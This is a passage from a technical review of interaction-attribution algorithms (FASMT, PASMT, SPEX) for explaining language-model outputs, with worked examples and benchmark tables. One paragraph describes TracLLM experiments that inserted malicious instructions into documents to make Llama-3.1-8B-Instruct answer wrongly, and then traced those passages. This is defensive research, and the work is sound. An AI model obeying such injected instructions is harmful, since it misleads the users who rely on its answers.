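The outputs also have to be numbers. If each mask showed only whether any interaction remained intact, as in classical group testing, the number of queries would have to grow exponentially with d or s, according to earlier results that Erginbas and colleagues cite. Methods based on the parity basis avoid that problem, but their query count includes a factor of at least 2^d for AND functions.

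### Rounds against evaluations

FASMT's economy has a price in waiting time, since each mask depends on the output of the one before. Erginbas and colleagues also describe a hybrid. It first runs PASMT with a weaker and smaller design, which narrows each interaction to a short list of candidate parts, and then runs FASMT within the remaining bins, some of which it can process in parallel. For the same 100 interactions, the formulas give the following numbers, with logarithms to base 2 and unknown constants left out:

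| Algorithm | Evaluations | Rounds | Evaluations here | Rounds here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT | O(sd log n) | 1 | 5,000 | 1 |
| PASMT | O(sd² log n) | O(d² log n) | 25,000 | 250 |
| Hybrid | O(sd log n) | O(d log n + sd) | 5,000 | 550 |
| FASMT | O(sd log(n/d)) | one per evaluation | 3,800 | 3,800 |

At 1.7 seconds per evaluation, FASMT would take nearly two hours regardless of the number of processors. PASMT would take about 12 hours on one processor and seven minutes on 100, and it becomes faster than FASMT at around seven processors. FASMT, the fully adaptive version, therefore suits someone who pays for each query or has a single machine. On a cluster, the non-adaptive transform of Kang and colleagues would be the fastest if its independence assumption holds.

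### When a zero does not mean empty

Pruning is safe only if a sum of 0 means that the bin is empty, so both algorithms must assume that nonzero coefficients never cancel. This assumption only has to hold for groups of coefficients that a series of pools can separate from the rest. Whether an efficient algorithm could work without the assumption is an open question.

Suppose the review is "Not bad, hardly funny, well shot", with invented coefficients of 3 for "not" and "bad" together, −3 for "hardly" and "funny" together, and 1 for "well". The full output is 1. With d = 2, FASMT first removes "not", "bad" and "hardly". The output is still 1, so the bin of sets containing any word in this pool sums to 0, and FASMT discards it even though it contains both pairs. FASMT returns only the coefficient of 1 for "well", which predicts the full sentence's output correctly but misses both interactions.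 If the false zero comes earlier in the order, it also causes errors in later rounds, because FASMT never subtracts the missing coefficients from later outputs and attributes them to the wrong sets.

Exact cancellation may be rare, but the small coefficients that disturb SMT's ratio test cause the opposite problem here, because bins that should count as empty do not sum to exactly 0. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026), which examines how fine-tuning changes the interactions in language models, reports that a small fraction of interactions are relatively large and the vast majority are close to zero. Since the pruning rule requires a sum of exactly 0, the algorithm would keep splitting bins that contain only negligible coefficients, and s in the formulas would become the number of all nonzero coefficients, however small.

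The obvious repair, pruning any bin whose sum is below some threshold, is unreliable because many small coefficients can add up to a large sum. For example, 10,000 leftover coefficients of size 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 1, as much as the three-word interaction in the worked example. The first bins are the largest, so the threshold is least reliable where a wrong decision loses the most. A threshold could also prune a bin whose large coefficients nearly cancel, such as 3 and −2.95. Erginbas and colleagues list noise as an open problem and suggest that error-tolerant pool designs might help, particularly for PASMT.

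### Circuits and metabolic networks

The experiments use hypergraphs, networks whose links, called hyperedges, can join more than two nodes. Each query selects a set of nodes and counts the hyperedges whose nodes are all in that set. This is the same problem as before, with an AND coefficient of 1 for each hyperedge.

Nine of the hypergraphs are logic circuits from a standard benchmark. Their nodes are gates and input terminals (243 to 3,719 per circuit), and their hyperedges are wires (211 to 3,611). The largest hyperedge in each circuit joins 9 to 17 nodes. The other nine are metabolic networks, whose nodes are chemical compounds (485 to 1,877 per network) and whose hyperedges are reactions (only 29 to 73). The largest reaction in each network involves 75 to 331 compounds. Erginbas and colleagues had removed reactions that involve a fifth or more of all the compounds. They compared FASMT's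 query count with the lower bound rather than with a rival algorithm, and say standard compressed-sensing methods cannot handle hypergraphs of this size. In separate tests on random hypergraphs, the query counts of both algorithms grew in line with the theorems.

The real hypergraphs are a better test of the new algorithms than random ones because their hyperedges are correlated and overlap, which the theory behind SMT excludes. They are also large. For the biggest circuit, sd log₂(n/d) is about 450,000 queries, which would take nine days at 1.7 seconds each. However, Erginbas and colleagues did not test a neural network, and their tests met three conditions that a language model does not: a computer with access to each hypergraph answered the queries without error; the nonzero coefficients were all positive, so they could not cancel; and all the other coefficients were exactly zero.

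### Adaptive masks for language models

Researchers who choose masks adaptively for language models mostly look for single parts of the input. The simplest method is binary search. *Delta Debugging for LLM-integrated Systems* (Zhu, Mansur and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gave a wrong answer about Amazon's cloud services and cited five passages in support. The answer was still wrong with only the first three passages, correct with only the first two, and wrong again with only the third, which was out of date.

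*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) applies the same halving to long documents. It divides the passages into groups, estimates a Shapley value for each group, keeps the K groups with the highest values, splits each in half and repeats. With 200 passages and K = 5 this takes six rounds, and the masks within a round can run in parallel. Because the method ranks groups, it does not need any effects to be exactly zero. A group's Shapley value includes its effect in combination with other groups, so the method can also find passages that matter only together, such as one that states Bob's favourite phrase and another that instructs the model to output it. However, it returns only a list of passages and does not show which ones act jointly.

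Wang and colleagues inserted malicious instructions into documents and tested whether TracLLM could find the passages that caused Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's wrong answer. On one of the three datasets, 94% of the passages TracLLM returned were malicious, compared with 68% for ordinary Shapley estimates with a similar running time. Scoring each passage on its own also reached 94%, and took 4 seconds instead of TracLLM's 404. Because the inserted instruction could produce the wrong answer by itself, this test shows little about how well TracLLM finds combinations.

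*Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (Pan, Murugesan and colleagues, 2026) introduces CAMAB, a method that uses the outputs so far to choose each mask. CAMAB gives each sentence a weight and maintains a probability distribution over the weights. In each round it samples a set of weights, runs the model on the sentences with positive weights and updates the distribution. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, removing the sentence CAMAB ranked highest after 20 evaluations lowered the average log-probability of the original answer by 0.50, compared with 0.27 for SHAP. After 100 evaluations the two methods were almost level, and SHAP was slightly ahead when the top three or five sentences were removed. CAMAB must also run its masks one at a time, whereas SHAP can run all of its masks at once.

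CAMAB's surrogate is a weighted sum of single sentences. Pan and colleagues argue that it captures interactions implicitly, through the correlations between the estimated weights. Their evidence is one example with 11 sentences. The update rule weakens the argument because the correlations depend only on which sentences the masks kept together. The model's outputs influence the correlations only by affecting the choice of later masks, so a correlation between two sentences' weights does not measure the sentences' joint effect on the answer.

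## SPEX: coded masks and how they are decoded

SMT's ratio test and the pruning rule of the adaptive algorithms both need exact sums, which a trained network does not provide. SPEX, which Kang and colleagues released in February 2025, a year before the adaptive algorithms, avoids this requirement by changing the basis and searching for parity coefficients. It keeps SMT's fixed masks, bins and peeling, but takes its mask patterns from error-correcting codes.

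### Why SPEX left the AND basis

In the AND basis, independent output errors of size σ produce an error of 2^(d/2)·σ in a coefficient of order d, or 2σ for a pair. Evaluating more masks does not reduce this error, because the formula that Kang and colleagues used for SMT only involves masks that remove every feature outside the coefficient's set. For a pair of words in a 100-word review, these are the four masks that keep both words, either one alone, or neither. The coefficient therefore depends entirely on the model's outputs on almost empty texts.

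Every evaluation, by contrast, can contribute to a parity coefficient. SPEX usually combines 256 outputs at a time, which reduces the error to σ/16. However, if no larger interaction contains the pair, its AND coefficient is four times its parity coefficient. Relative to the size of the coefficient, the parity estimate is still eight times as accurate for a pair and nearly three times as accurate for a set of five.

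The parity terms are orthogonal, so the squared errors of all 2ⁿ parity coefficients add up to the average squared error of the outputs. For AND coefficients, the total is 3ⁿ times as large, or about 3.5 billion times for 20 parts.

Translating the result into AND coefficients, which Kang and colleagues describe as straightforward, brings back some of this error. The translation multiplies by (−2)^|T|, so an error of 0.01 in the parity coefficient of a set of five becomes an error of 0.32 in its AND coefficient. The error is limited because the surrogate has few terms to translate.

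### Groups that flip parts

In classical pooling, such as Dorfman's blood tests, a pool tests positive whether it contains one special item or three. In SPEX, a set's parity term changes sign each time a mask switches one member of the set on or off, so two switches cancel. This is the arithmetic of XOR, in which 1 + 1 = 0. Most error-correcting codes use the same arithmetic, so SPEX is closer to coding theory than to classical pooling.

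A mask can be written as a string m of n digits, with 1 for each part kept, and a set as a string k, with 1 for each member. The set's term is then (−1)^(m·k), where m·k counts the members that the mask keeps. Adding a second string to m digit by digit, with 1 + 1 = 0, removes kept parts and restores removed parts wherever the second string has a 1.

SPEX first draws b random groups of parts, with each part joining each group with probability 1/2. The groups are the rows of a matrix M. Starting from the empty input, the algorithm flips every combination of groups, which gives 2^b masks. It evaluates the model on each and applies the parity formula to the outputs, as if each group were a single part. This yields 2^b bin sums:

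U(j) = Σ of F(k), over all sets k with Mk = j

Each digit of j records whether the set has an even number of members in a group (0) or an odd number (1).

Random groups also remove a weakness of SMT. With seven pools, SMT put a set of four parts and a five-part set containing it in the same bin 58% of the time. With seven random parity groups, the extra part joins each group with probability 1/2, and each group it joins changes one digit of the bin. The two sets share a bin only if the extra part joins none of the groups, which has probability 1/128, or 0.8%. The same probability holds for any two different sets, however much they overlap.

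To identify the members of a set, SPEX repeats the whole batch of masks with a shift. A shift is a string p that flips the same additional parts in every mask of the batch. The bins keep their contents, but some coefficients change sign:

U_p(j) = Σ of (−1)^(p·k) · F(k), over all sets k with Mk = j

If the shift flips only part i, the coefficients that change sign are exactly those whose sets contain i. In a singleton, n such shifts, one for each part, identify all the members of the coefficient's set. If a shift changes the size of the bin's sum rather than just its sign, the bin contains more than one coefficient.

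### A case with four parts

Suppose n = 4 and the only nonzero coefficients are F({1, 2}) = 3 and F({3}) = −2. The first matrix has rows 1010 and 0111, so the groups are {1, 3} and {2, 3, 4}. The first mask keeps nothing, the second keeps parts 1 and 3, the third keeps parts 2, 3 and 4, and the fourth keeps parts 1, 2 and 4. The fourth mask omits part 3 because it belongs to both groups and flips twice. The outputs are 1, −1, −1 and 1.

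The set {1, 2} has one member in each group, and so does {3}, so both coefficients fall into bin 11. The value there is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1, the sum of the two coefficients, 3 − 2. The other three bins are empty.

The second matrix has rows 1000 and 0010, so its groups are just part 1 and part 3. Now {1, 2} falls into bin 10 and {3} into bin 01. Flipping one part at a time gives these sums:

| Bin | No shift | Flip 1 | Flip 2 | Flip 3 | Flip 4 |
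|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first matrix, bin 11 | 1 | −5 | −5 | 5 | 1 |
| second matrix, bin 10 | 3 | −3 | −3 | 3 | 3 |
| first matrix, bin 11, after subtracting {1, 2} | −2 | −2 | −2 | 2 | −2 |

In the first row the sizes differ, so the bin is not a singleton. In the second row only the sign changes, for parts 1 and 2, so the coefficient is 3 on {1, 2}. The decoder can now compute what {1, 2} contributes to the mixed bin under every shift (3, −3, −3, 3 and 3) and subtract it. The remainder changes sign only for part 3, which gives −2 on {3}. Here, bin 01 of the second matrix would have revealed {3} directly, but when there are many coefficients, some are never alone in a bin until the decoder has subtracted others.

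This example is too small to save any evaluations. Two matrices with four masks each, used once without a shift and once with each of four shifts, give 40 planned evaluations, but only 16 different masks exist. The first matrix and its shifts already use all 16.

### Fewer shifts with an error-correcting code

Flipping parts one at a time takes n shifts, each of which repeats the whole batch of masks, and most of these shifts flip parts that do not matter. Since important sets are small, far fewer yes-or-no answers should be enough. SPEX gets close to the minimum by choosing its shifts from a BCH code. Engineers have long used these codes, invented by Bose, Chaudhuri and Hocquenghem around 1960, to correct errors in digital messages.

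With such a code, the sender appends p check digits to a message of n digits. Each check digit is the parity of a fixed selection of message digits. The receiver can then correct up to t wrong digits anywhere in the message or the check digits.

In SPEX, the message is the string k that lists the members of an interaction. Each of the p shifts flips one of the fixed selections of parts, and the bin changes sign if the interaction has an odd number of members in that selection. These sign changes supply the p check digits. The decoder does not receive the message itself, so it fills the message's n places with zeros. An interaction has few members, so the zeros are wrong in only |k| places, and the code corrects these places as if they were transmission errors. The corrected places are the members of the interaction.

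The condition for success is

(number of wrong signs) + (order of the interaction) ≤ t

With t = 5, decoding tolerates up to three wrong signs for a pair and none for a set of five. Larger sets exceed the limit even when every sign is correct.

This works because any two codewords differ in at least 2t + 1 places. (The appendix of the SPEX paper swaps the distance and the number of correctable errors in this relation.) Two sets of at most t parts differ in at most 2t message places, so their check digits must differ in at least one place. Two pairs differ in at most four message places, so when t = 5 their check digits differ in at least seven places, and a pair can still be identified correctly when three signs are wrong.

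If t is too small, the decoder can assign a coefficient to the wrong set, as the example with four parts shows. A Hamming code, the simplest member of this family, has t = 1 and needs three check digits for four parts. The corresponding shifts might flip {1, 2, 4}, {1, 3, 4} and {2, 3, 4}. Part 3 is only in the second and third of these sets, so the coefficient of {3} keeps its sign under the first shift and changes it under the other two. The coefficient of {1, 2} follows the same pattern, because the first set contains both parts and the other two contain one each. The decoder would therefore report the coefficient of {1, 2} as belonging to {3}.

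SPEX guards against such mistakes by checking that Mk = j before it accepts a set, meaning that the decoded set belongs in the bin where it was found. With the second matrix, the decoder rejects {3} because that set belongs in bin 01 and the coefficient was in bin 10. With the first matrix, both sets belong in bin 11, so the error would pass the check. With 256 bins, a wrong set has about a 1 in 256 chance of passing.

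BCH codes come in lengths of 2^r − 1 digits, of which at most r·t are check digits. For 100 parts and t = 5, a length of 127 is too short, because it has 35 check digits and room for only 92 parts. The next length, 255, has 40 check digits and room for 215 parts, and SPEX drops the unused positions. SPEX therefore needs 40 shifts instead of 100, which is not far above the theoretical minimum of 27 error-free answers.

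### Hard and soft decoding

In a real model, every bin contains a huge number of small coefficients besides any large one. Kang and colleagues treat the small ones as noise. In hard decoding, they divide each shifted sum by the unshifted one and record a 1 if the ratio is negative and a 0 if it is positive. The BCH decoder then processes the resulting string.

With more bins, fewer signs are wrong. Suppose the outputs have a variance of 1 and the large coefficients account for 80% of it. The other 20% spreads over the bins, so with 256 bins the typical disturbance in each sum is √(0.2/256), or about 0.028. If the disturbance behaves like Gaussian noise, a coefficient of 0.046, which accounts for 0.2% of the variance, has the wrong sign in about 5% of the sums when no other large coefficient shares its bin. With 16 bins, a coefficient would have to account for 3.4% of the variance to have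 the same error rate.

A 5% error rate does little harm when decoding small sets but severe harm with larger ones. With 40 independent signs, the decoding condition holds for 95% of single parts, 86% of pairs, 68% of triples, 40% of sets of four and 13% of sets of five. This matters for AND interactions because an AND of five parts spreads evenly over 32 parity coefficients. Each coefficient is small, and the decoder has the least room for error on those of the highest order.

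Hard decoding also fails for a set of any order if small coefficients reverse the sign of the unshifted sum, because every ratio then has the wrong sign.

Soft decoding uses the size of each ratio as well as its sign. A ratio near zero could easily have had the other sign, so its digit is doubtful, and a decoder that keeps only the sign loses this information. SPEX uses a Chase decoder, which lists the most likely strings and tries them in order. For instance, if two of the 40 ratios are close to zero, the list will include the original string and the versions with one or both of those digits reversed. The decoder uses the result from the first string that decodes successfully. This can recover a set even when more signs are wrong than the condition for hard decoding allows.

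The ranking of the strings is a heuristic, because the ratio measures the strength of the evidence properly only if the noise is Gaussian and the large coefficient dominates the unshifted sum. Kang and colleagues say that they do not know what the noise looks like in practice. They also say that coding theory offers faster soft decoders with similar performance.

### Message passing

Once a set has passed the check, SPEX estimates its coefficient from the p shifted sums. It flips the signs of the sums that the set's membership should have made negative, then averages all p. The set's coefficient contributes fully to every term, while the other coefficients in the bin change sign from term to term and largely cancel. With 40 shifts, a second coefficient with unrelated signs typically keeps about a sixth of its size in the average.

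The algorithm also correlates the sums with the expected pattern of signs, and it accepts the set only if the correlation exceeds a threshold, 0.9 by default. Up to three bins, one per matrix, may yield the same set, and SPEX averages their estimates. It subtracts the average from the set's bin in all three matrices, under every shift, and puts these bins back on the list for decoding. The process stops when no bin yields anything new.

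Kang and colleagues call this message passing because it resembles a network in which bins send estimates to coefficients and coefficients send corrections back. Unlike in SMT's peeling, no estimate is final. If SPEX subtracts too much, the excess stays in the bin with the opposite sign, and a later round can decode the same set again and adjust its coefficient.

We can illustrate the correction with the mixed bin of the four-part example, using no acceptance threshold and no other bin. The shifted sums are −5, −5, 5 and 1. Their signs decode to {1, 2}, because its coefficient, 3, is larger in magnitude than the coefficient of {3}, which is −2. The first estimate for {1, 2} is (5 + 5 + 5 + 1)/4 = 4, which is too large. After we subtract its contribution, the signs of the remaining sums decode to {3}, with an estimate of −1.5. The next round finds {1, 2} again and corrects its estimate by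 −0.75, to 3.25. The round after that finds {3} again and brings its estimate to −1.875. Each pair of rounds reduces both errors to a quarter of their previous size.

The number of coefficients the bins can hold depends mainly on b. With 256 bins and 100 large coefficients, a given coefficient is alone in its bin in about two thirds of the matrices, and about 97% of coefficients are alone in at least one of three matrices. A theorem in *SPRIGHT* (Li, Bradley and colleagues, 2015) shows that three matrices suffice if each has at least 0.41 bins per coefficient. This would allow about 630 coefficients for b = 8 and 39 for b = 4. These numbers are optimistic for SPEX, since the theorem assumes that the coefficients are placed at random and that the singleton bins are already known. Even 630 parity coefficients would cover only about 20 separate AND interactions of five parts.

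### Counting the evaluations

With C matrices, SPEX evaluates 2^b masks for each matrix, once without a shift and once for each of the p shifts:

evaluations = C · 2^b · (p + 1)

Kang and colleagues use C = 3, b = 8 and t = 5. For 100 parts, p = 40 and the count is 3 · 256 · 41 = 31,488. Strictly speaking this is an upper limit, because some masks may coincide, but for long inputs hardly any do. The number of parts enters only through p, which increases by between five and eight each time the code length roughly doubles:

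| Parts | Code length | Shifts p | Evaluations, b = 4 | Evaluations, b = 6 | Evaluations, b = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–11 | 31 | 20 | 1,008 | 4,032 | 16,128 |
| 12–36 | 63 | 27 | 1,344 | 5,376 | 21,504 |
| 37–92 | 127 | 35 | 1,728 | 6,912 | 27,648 |
| 93–215 | 255 | 40 | 1,968 | 7,872 | 31,488 |
| 216–466 | 511 | 45 | 2,208 | 8,832 | 35,328 |
| 467–973 | 1,023 | 50 | 2,448 | 9,792 | 39,168 |
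| 974–1,992 | 2,047 | 55 | 2,688 | 10,752 | 43,008 |

The number of evaluations rises by only 37% as the input grows from 100 parts to nearly 2,000. Flipping parts one at a time with the same bins would take 768,768 evaluations for 1,000 parts, 18 times as many as the code needs. The design is wasteful for short inputs. Inputs of up to 14 parts have at most 16,384 possible masks, and evaluating all of them takes fewer evaluations than the design does with b = 8.

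The number of masks depends far more on b than on the length of the input, since raising b by one doubles it. The value of b also has to be chosen before anyone knows how many large coefficients the function has. If there are too many for the bins, the decoder gets stuck, and fixing this requires a larger and mostly new set of masks.

At 1.7 seconds per evaluation, the speed reported for attention heads, 31,488 evaluations take about 15 hours on one processor. Setting b = 4 reduces this to 56 minutes. As with SMT, the evaluations can be split across many processors. Butler and colleagues, who include most of SPEX's developers, later wrote that SPEX could require too much computation to be practical for large models.

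Decoding takes little compute by comparison. Its running time grows roughly as s·d·n·log n, where s is the number of large coefficients and d is their highest order, whereas the running time of methods that list every candidate grows as n^d.

Listing the candidates is still reasonable when n and d are small. With 100 parts there are 5,051 parity terms up to order two and 166,751 up to order three, and a LASSO regression can often handle that many. Kang and colleagues say that regression on parity terms typically gives more faithful surrogates than Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf, which fit AND terms. They suggest that a refined version of SPEX would choose between the regression and the full decoder based on n and d.

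### Where the algorithm came from

SPEX builds on research into the sparse Walsh–Hadamard transform, which finds a few large parity coefficients among 2ⁿ. The SparseFHT algorithm does this for outputs without noise, and Li and colleagues extended it to noisy outputs in SPRIGHT, first presented in 2014. SPEX takes its bins, shifts, sign test and peeling decoder from this work.

SPRIGHT does not assume low order, so a large coefficient may belong to any of the 2ⁿ sets, and the decoder has to determine every digit of k separately. Without noise, this takes n shifts. For noisy outputs, Li and colleagues give two practical designs. The simpler one takes about n random shifts and repeats each one n times, flipping a different single part each time. A majority vote then decides whether each part is a member. For 100 parts, this takes on the order of 10,000 shifts. The other design uses an error-correcting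 code and needs only a fixed multiple of n shifts, but it checks the sign of the coefficient by measuring the unshifted sum many times. This repetition does not reduce the error if a language model always gives the same output for the same mask.

*Efficiently Learning Fourier Sparse Set Functions* (Amrollahi, Zandieh and colleagues, 2019) added the assumption of low order and the random matrices that SPEX uses. SPRIGHT's proofs assume that the large coefficients are randomly distributed among all sets, which is false for many functions of interest, such as decision trees. With a random matrix, the coefficients can be anywhere, because the randomness comes from the design of the masks instead.

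To find the members of a small set, Amrollahi and colleagues scatter the parts over buckets, so that most members share a bucket with no other member, and run a binary search in each bucket. They then remove the members they have found and repeat with fewer buckets. The total is O(sd log n) evaluations, the same growth as SMT's, but the constant is large. The proof uses at least 128d buckets, rounded up to a power of two, which gives 1,024 for sets of five. On an input of 100 parts, about nine parts in ten would be alone in their bucket, and the design would need almost as many evaluations as flipping parts one at a time.

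SPEX is new in using a BCH code for the shifts, which achieves similar growth with a small constant. Kang and colleagues also added the soft decoder and the revisable estimates. They report that the original SPRIGHT failed on every problem in their paper. Their software derives from the code for *Efficiently Computing Sparse Fourier Transforms of q-ary Functions* (Erginbas, Kang and colleagues, 2023), which treats functions whose inputs can take more than two values, such as the letters of a biological sequence.

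No theorem establishes how many evaluations SPEX needs for a given accuracy or how often it fails, because Kang and colleagues leave the theoretical analysis to future work. SPRIGHT's theorems assume coefficients at random positions, with values drawn from a finite set, and Gaussian noise, whereas the noise in SPEX consists mostly of the model's own small coefficients. Amrollahi and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 90%, a robust version of their algorithm approximates any function nearly as well as the best surrogate with s low-order terms. But their proof depends on their algorithm's buckets and binary searches, so it does not cover SPEX.

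Kang and colleagues suggest analysing the message passing with density evolution, a technique from coding theory that follows the average share of unresolved links between bins and coefficients from one round to the next. Li and colleagues used it for a decoder assumed to identify singleton bins correctly, and then had to show separately that noise rarely leads to a wrong decision about a bin. For SPEX, that second step would have to cover the BCH decoder, the acceptance threshold and small coefficients that are not random.

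## How well SPEX explains language-model outputs

Since no theorem covers SPEX, the case for it rests on experiments. Kang and colleagues ran the main ones on three collections of text in which a model has to combine parts of the input:

- Sentiment: 160 film reviews, 20 in each of eight length groups between 8 and 2,047 words. The model is DistilBERT, a small relative of BERT, fine-tuned to classify sentiment.
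- DROP: 100 questions about a paragraph that require counting, adding or sorting. The parts are the words of the paragraph.
- HotpotQA: 100 questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The parts are sentences.

Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small Meta model from 2024, answered the questions in the last two. For each input, Kang and colleagues gave every method the same number of masks, the number SPEX needs with b = 8. They then compared the surrogates with the model on 10,000 random test masks.

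### Faithfulness by input length

The average R² in each length group was:

| Text | Parts | SPEX | LIME | Banzhaf | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Sentiment | 16–31 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Sentiment | 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.68 | −0.25 |
| Sentiment | 64–127 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.66 | −1.17 |
| Sentiment | 128–255 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.63 | −3.94 |
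| Sentiment | 256–511 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −6.77 |
| Sentiment | 512–1,023 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.61 | −4.78 |
| Sentiment | 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| DROP | 32–63 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.29 | −0.07 |
| DROP | 64–127 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| DROP | 128–255 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| DROP | 256–511 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.44 | −5.29 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.48 | −0.23 |
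| HotpotQA | 8–15 | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.38 | −1.09 |
| HotpotQA | 16–31 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| HotpotQA | 32–63 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

SPEX has the highest score in every row, although indices that include pairs score much closer to it on short inputs. In the ten groups with at least 64 parts, SPEX's lead over the Banzhaf values ranges from 0.04 to 0.24 and averages 0.14. Most groups have only about 20 examples, and Kang and colleagues give no standard errors for the averages, so the smallest leads could be due to chance.

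The Banzhaf column is the most useful comparison because its R² is roughly the share of the variance that single parts explain. Kang and colleagues estimated Banzhaf values by regression on random masks, which gives the best weighted sum of single parts, apart from estimation error. The remaining variance comes from interactions. In reviews of 256 to 511 words, the remainder is 0.38, and the R² of SPEX is 0.14 higher than that of Banzhaf, so SPEX captures a little over a third of it. In DROP paragraphs of the same length, SPEX gains only 0.04 out of 0.56. SPEX therefore misses most of the variance due to interactions in long inputs.

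Results on the shortest inputs are weak evidence of how well SPEX predicts new masks. For inputs of up to 14 parts, SPEX plans more evaluations than there are masks, so the methods were fitted on most of the test masks. Evaluating every mask of such an input and computing all the coefficients would give an R² of exactly 1. SPEX reached 0.87 on the shortest HotpotQA examples, so the shortfall there comes mainly from the decoder, not from too few evaluations.

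Kang and colleagues also repeated the comparison with a quarter and a sixteenth of the masks. SPEX often beat the single-feature methods even with a sixteenth.

### Why SHAP scores below zero

An R² of −17.31 means the squared error is about 18 times the variance of the model's output. Kang and colleagues do not find this surprising, since Shapley values are designed to add up to the right total, not to predict masked outputs.

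Much of the error probably comes from the SHAP surrogate predicting the wrong average output. The surrogate starts at f(none) and adds the scores of the parts present, so with half the parts present, its average prediction is midway between f(none) and f(all). The real model's average output can be far from that midpoint.

Suppose a review scores 4 in full and 0 with every word masked, and half-masked versions average 3 with a standard deviation of 0.5. SHAP's predictions for these versions average 2. The mean squared error is then at least 1, while the variance is 0.25, so R² is at most −3, even if SHAP ranks all the words correctly. In a longer review, each word usually affects the score less, so the outputs vary less from mask to mask and the same gap between the averages lowers R² further.

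R² also has no lower limit, so one bad example can greatly lower an average. In a group of 20, one example with an R² of −100 lowers the average by 5. This may be why SHAP scores −5.29 in one DROP group and close to 0 in the others.

LIME and the Banzhaf values are therefore fairer rivals for SPEX in a test of prediction.

### Half-masked texts and the removal test

All these R² values come from random masks, so they mostly measure how well the explanations match the model on half-masked texts. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) points out more generally that a small prediction error shows that an explanation is faithful under the distribution of masks used in the test.

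An interaction can strongly affect the output for the full text but barely affect R². Suppose ten words add 3 to the output when all ten are present and otherwise have no effect. Only one random mask in 1,024 keeps all ten. If the rest of the output has a variance of 1, a surrogate that omits this interaction loses less than 0.01 of R². But its prediction for the full text is too low by 3, and it fails to predict the drop of 3 when any one of the ten words is removed.

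The removal test is a partial reply, because it uses texts that are nearly complete. For a given number r, each method chooses the r parts whose removal it expects to change the output most. Researchers then remove those parts and run the model. If S* is the set of parts that remain, the score is

Rem(r) = |f(all) − f(S*)| / |f(all)|

On inputs of 32 to 63 parts, SPEX beat every other method on DROP and HotpotQA. On the sentiment reviews, it roughly matched the indices that include pairs of features. On longer inputs, it beat all the single-feature methods. These results count in its favour because one might expect SHAP to have the advantage here, since SHAP concentrates on masks that remove very little or nearly everything, while SPEX learns from masks that remove about half the text.

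However, the test only checks which parts a method ranks highest. A surrogate can rank the right words highest while poorly estimating how much they matter or which ones work together. The denominator is also a problem, because f(all) is close to zero when the model is confident in a generated answer. A drop of 1 gives a score of 50 if f(all) is −0.02 but only 2 if it is −0.5, so confident answers can dominate an average.

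Removing words also makes the text unusual. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that the drop after a deletion reflects both the importance of the deleted content and the effect of giving the model an unfamiliar input. The paper includes a control that deletes the same amount of content at random. In Kang and colleagues' test, every method removes the same number of parts, which makes the comparison fairer. But a method could still score better by choosing words whose removal makes the input most unfamiliar to the model.

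*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares explanations made of single tokens, token pairs and pairs of longer spans. It also removes the same number of tokens for each type of explanation, and it adds the reverse test, which keeps only the chosen tokens. Kang and colleagues did not run the reverse test, which would have checked the surrogates on nearly empty texts.

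### What stands in for a missing word

In all three collections, Kang and colleagues replaced masked words with the token for unknown words. A language model's output may then change because a text full of these tokens is unusual, rather than because it contains less information. *Noiser* (2025) warns that even minor substitutions can produce text unlike what a model was trained on and make its predictions unstable.

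Recent papers disagree about the remedy. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) acknowledges that every masking method has a weakness but recommends a dedicated mask token, which it says removes a word's meaning without introducing artefacts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) claims only that a mask token is a meaningful baseline for its own model, because that token appeared very often in the model's training. Ordinary models that generate text from left to right, such as Llama, have no such baseline, because they were not trained to treat padding or an empty embedding as missing information.

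Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) measured the effect directly in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*. They call it missingness bias and define it as the change in how often a model predicts each class when parts of its inputs are missing. In one case, an image model correctly found a tumour in a brain scan, but blacking out irrelevant patches made it switch to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible.

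They also tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on medical questions, replacing up to 90% of the words with the string UNKWORDS. Across their experiments, the bias depended strongly on how much of the input was missing. Other ways of removing input, which for text meant deleting the words, gave inconsistent results. A high R² on half-masked texts is therefore harder to interpret, because the surrogate may be accurately predicting how the model responds to placeholders.

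Such a reaction would also change the scores. Suppose each placeholder lowers a review's score by the same amount. Every word then appears to make the review more positive, because keeping it avoids one placeholder. If the total drop grows with the square of the share of words masked, every pair of words also gets a small interaction. A 400-word review has 79,800 of these interactions, each far too small for SPEX to find, but together they are about as large as the drop from masking the whole text.

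Sridhar and colleagues removed much of the bias by applying a linear transformation to the model's raw scores, fitted so that predictions on masked inputs agree with those on complete ones. If the value function is a single number, one fixed linear correction would rescale all of a refitted surrogate's interactions equally and leave its R² unchanged. But their better-performing version uses a different correction for each share of missing parts, which could change which interactions SPEX reports. Kang and colleagues did not compare different placeholders. The small differences in the CLIP experiment described earlier are somewhat reassuring, but a model that matches images with captions may not react like one that generates text.

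### Agreement with human-marked sentences

HotpotQA comes with human annotations that mark the sentences needed to answer each question. Kang and colleagues used them to check the ten most important interactions that each method reported. If A is the set of marked sentences and Tᵢ is the i-th interaction on the list, the score is

Recovery = (1/r) · Σ over i = 1 to r of |A ∩ Tᵢ| / |Tᵢ|

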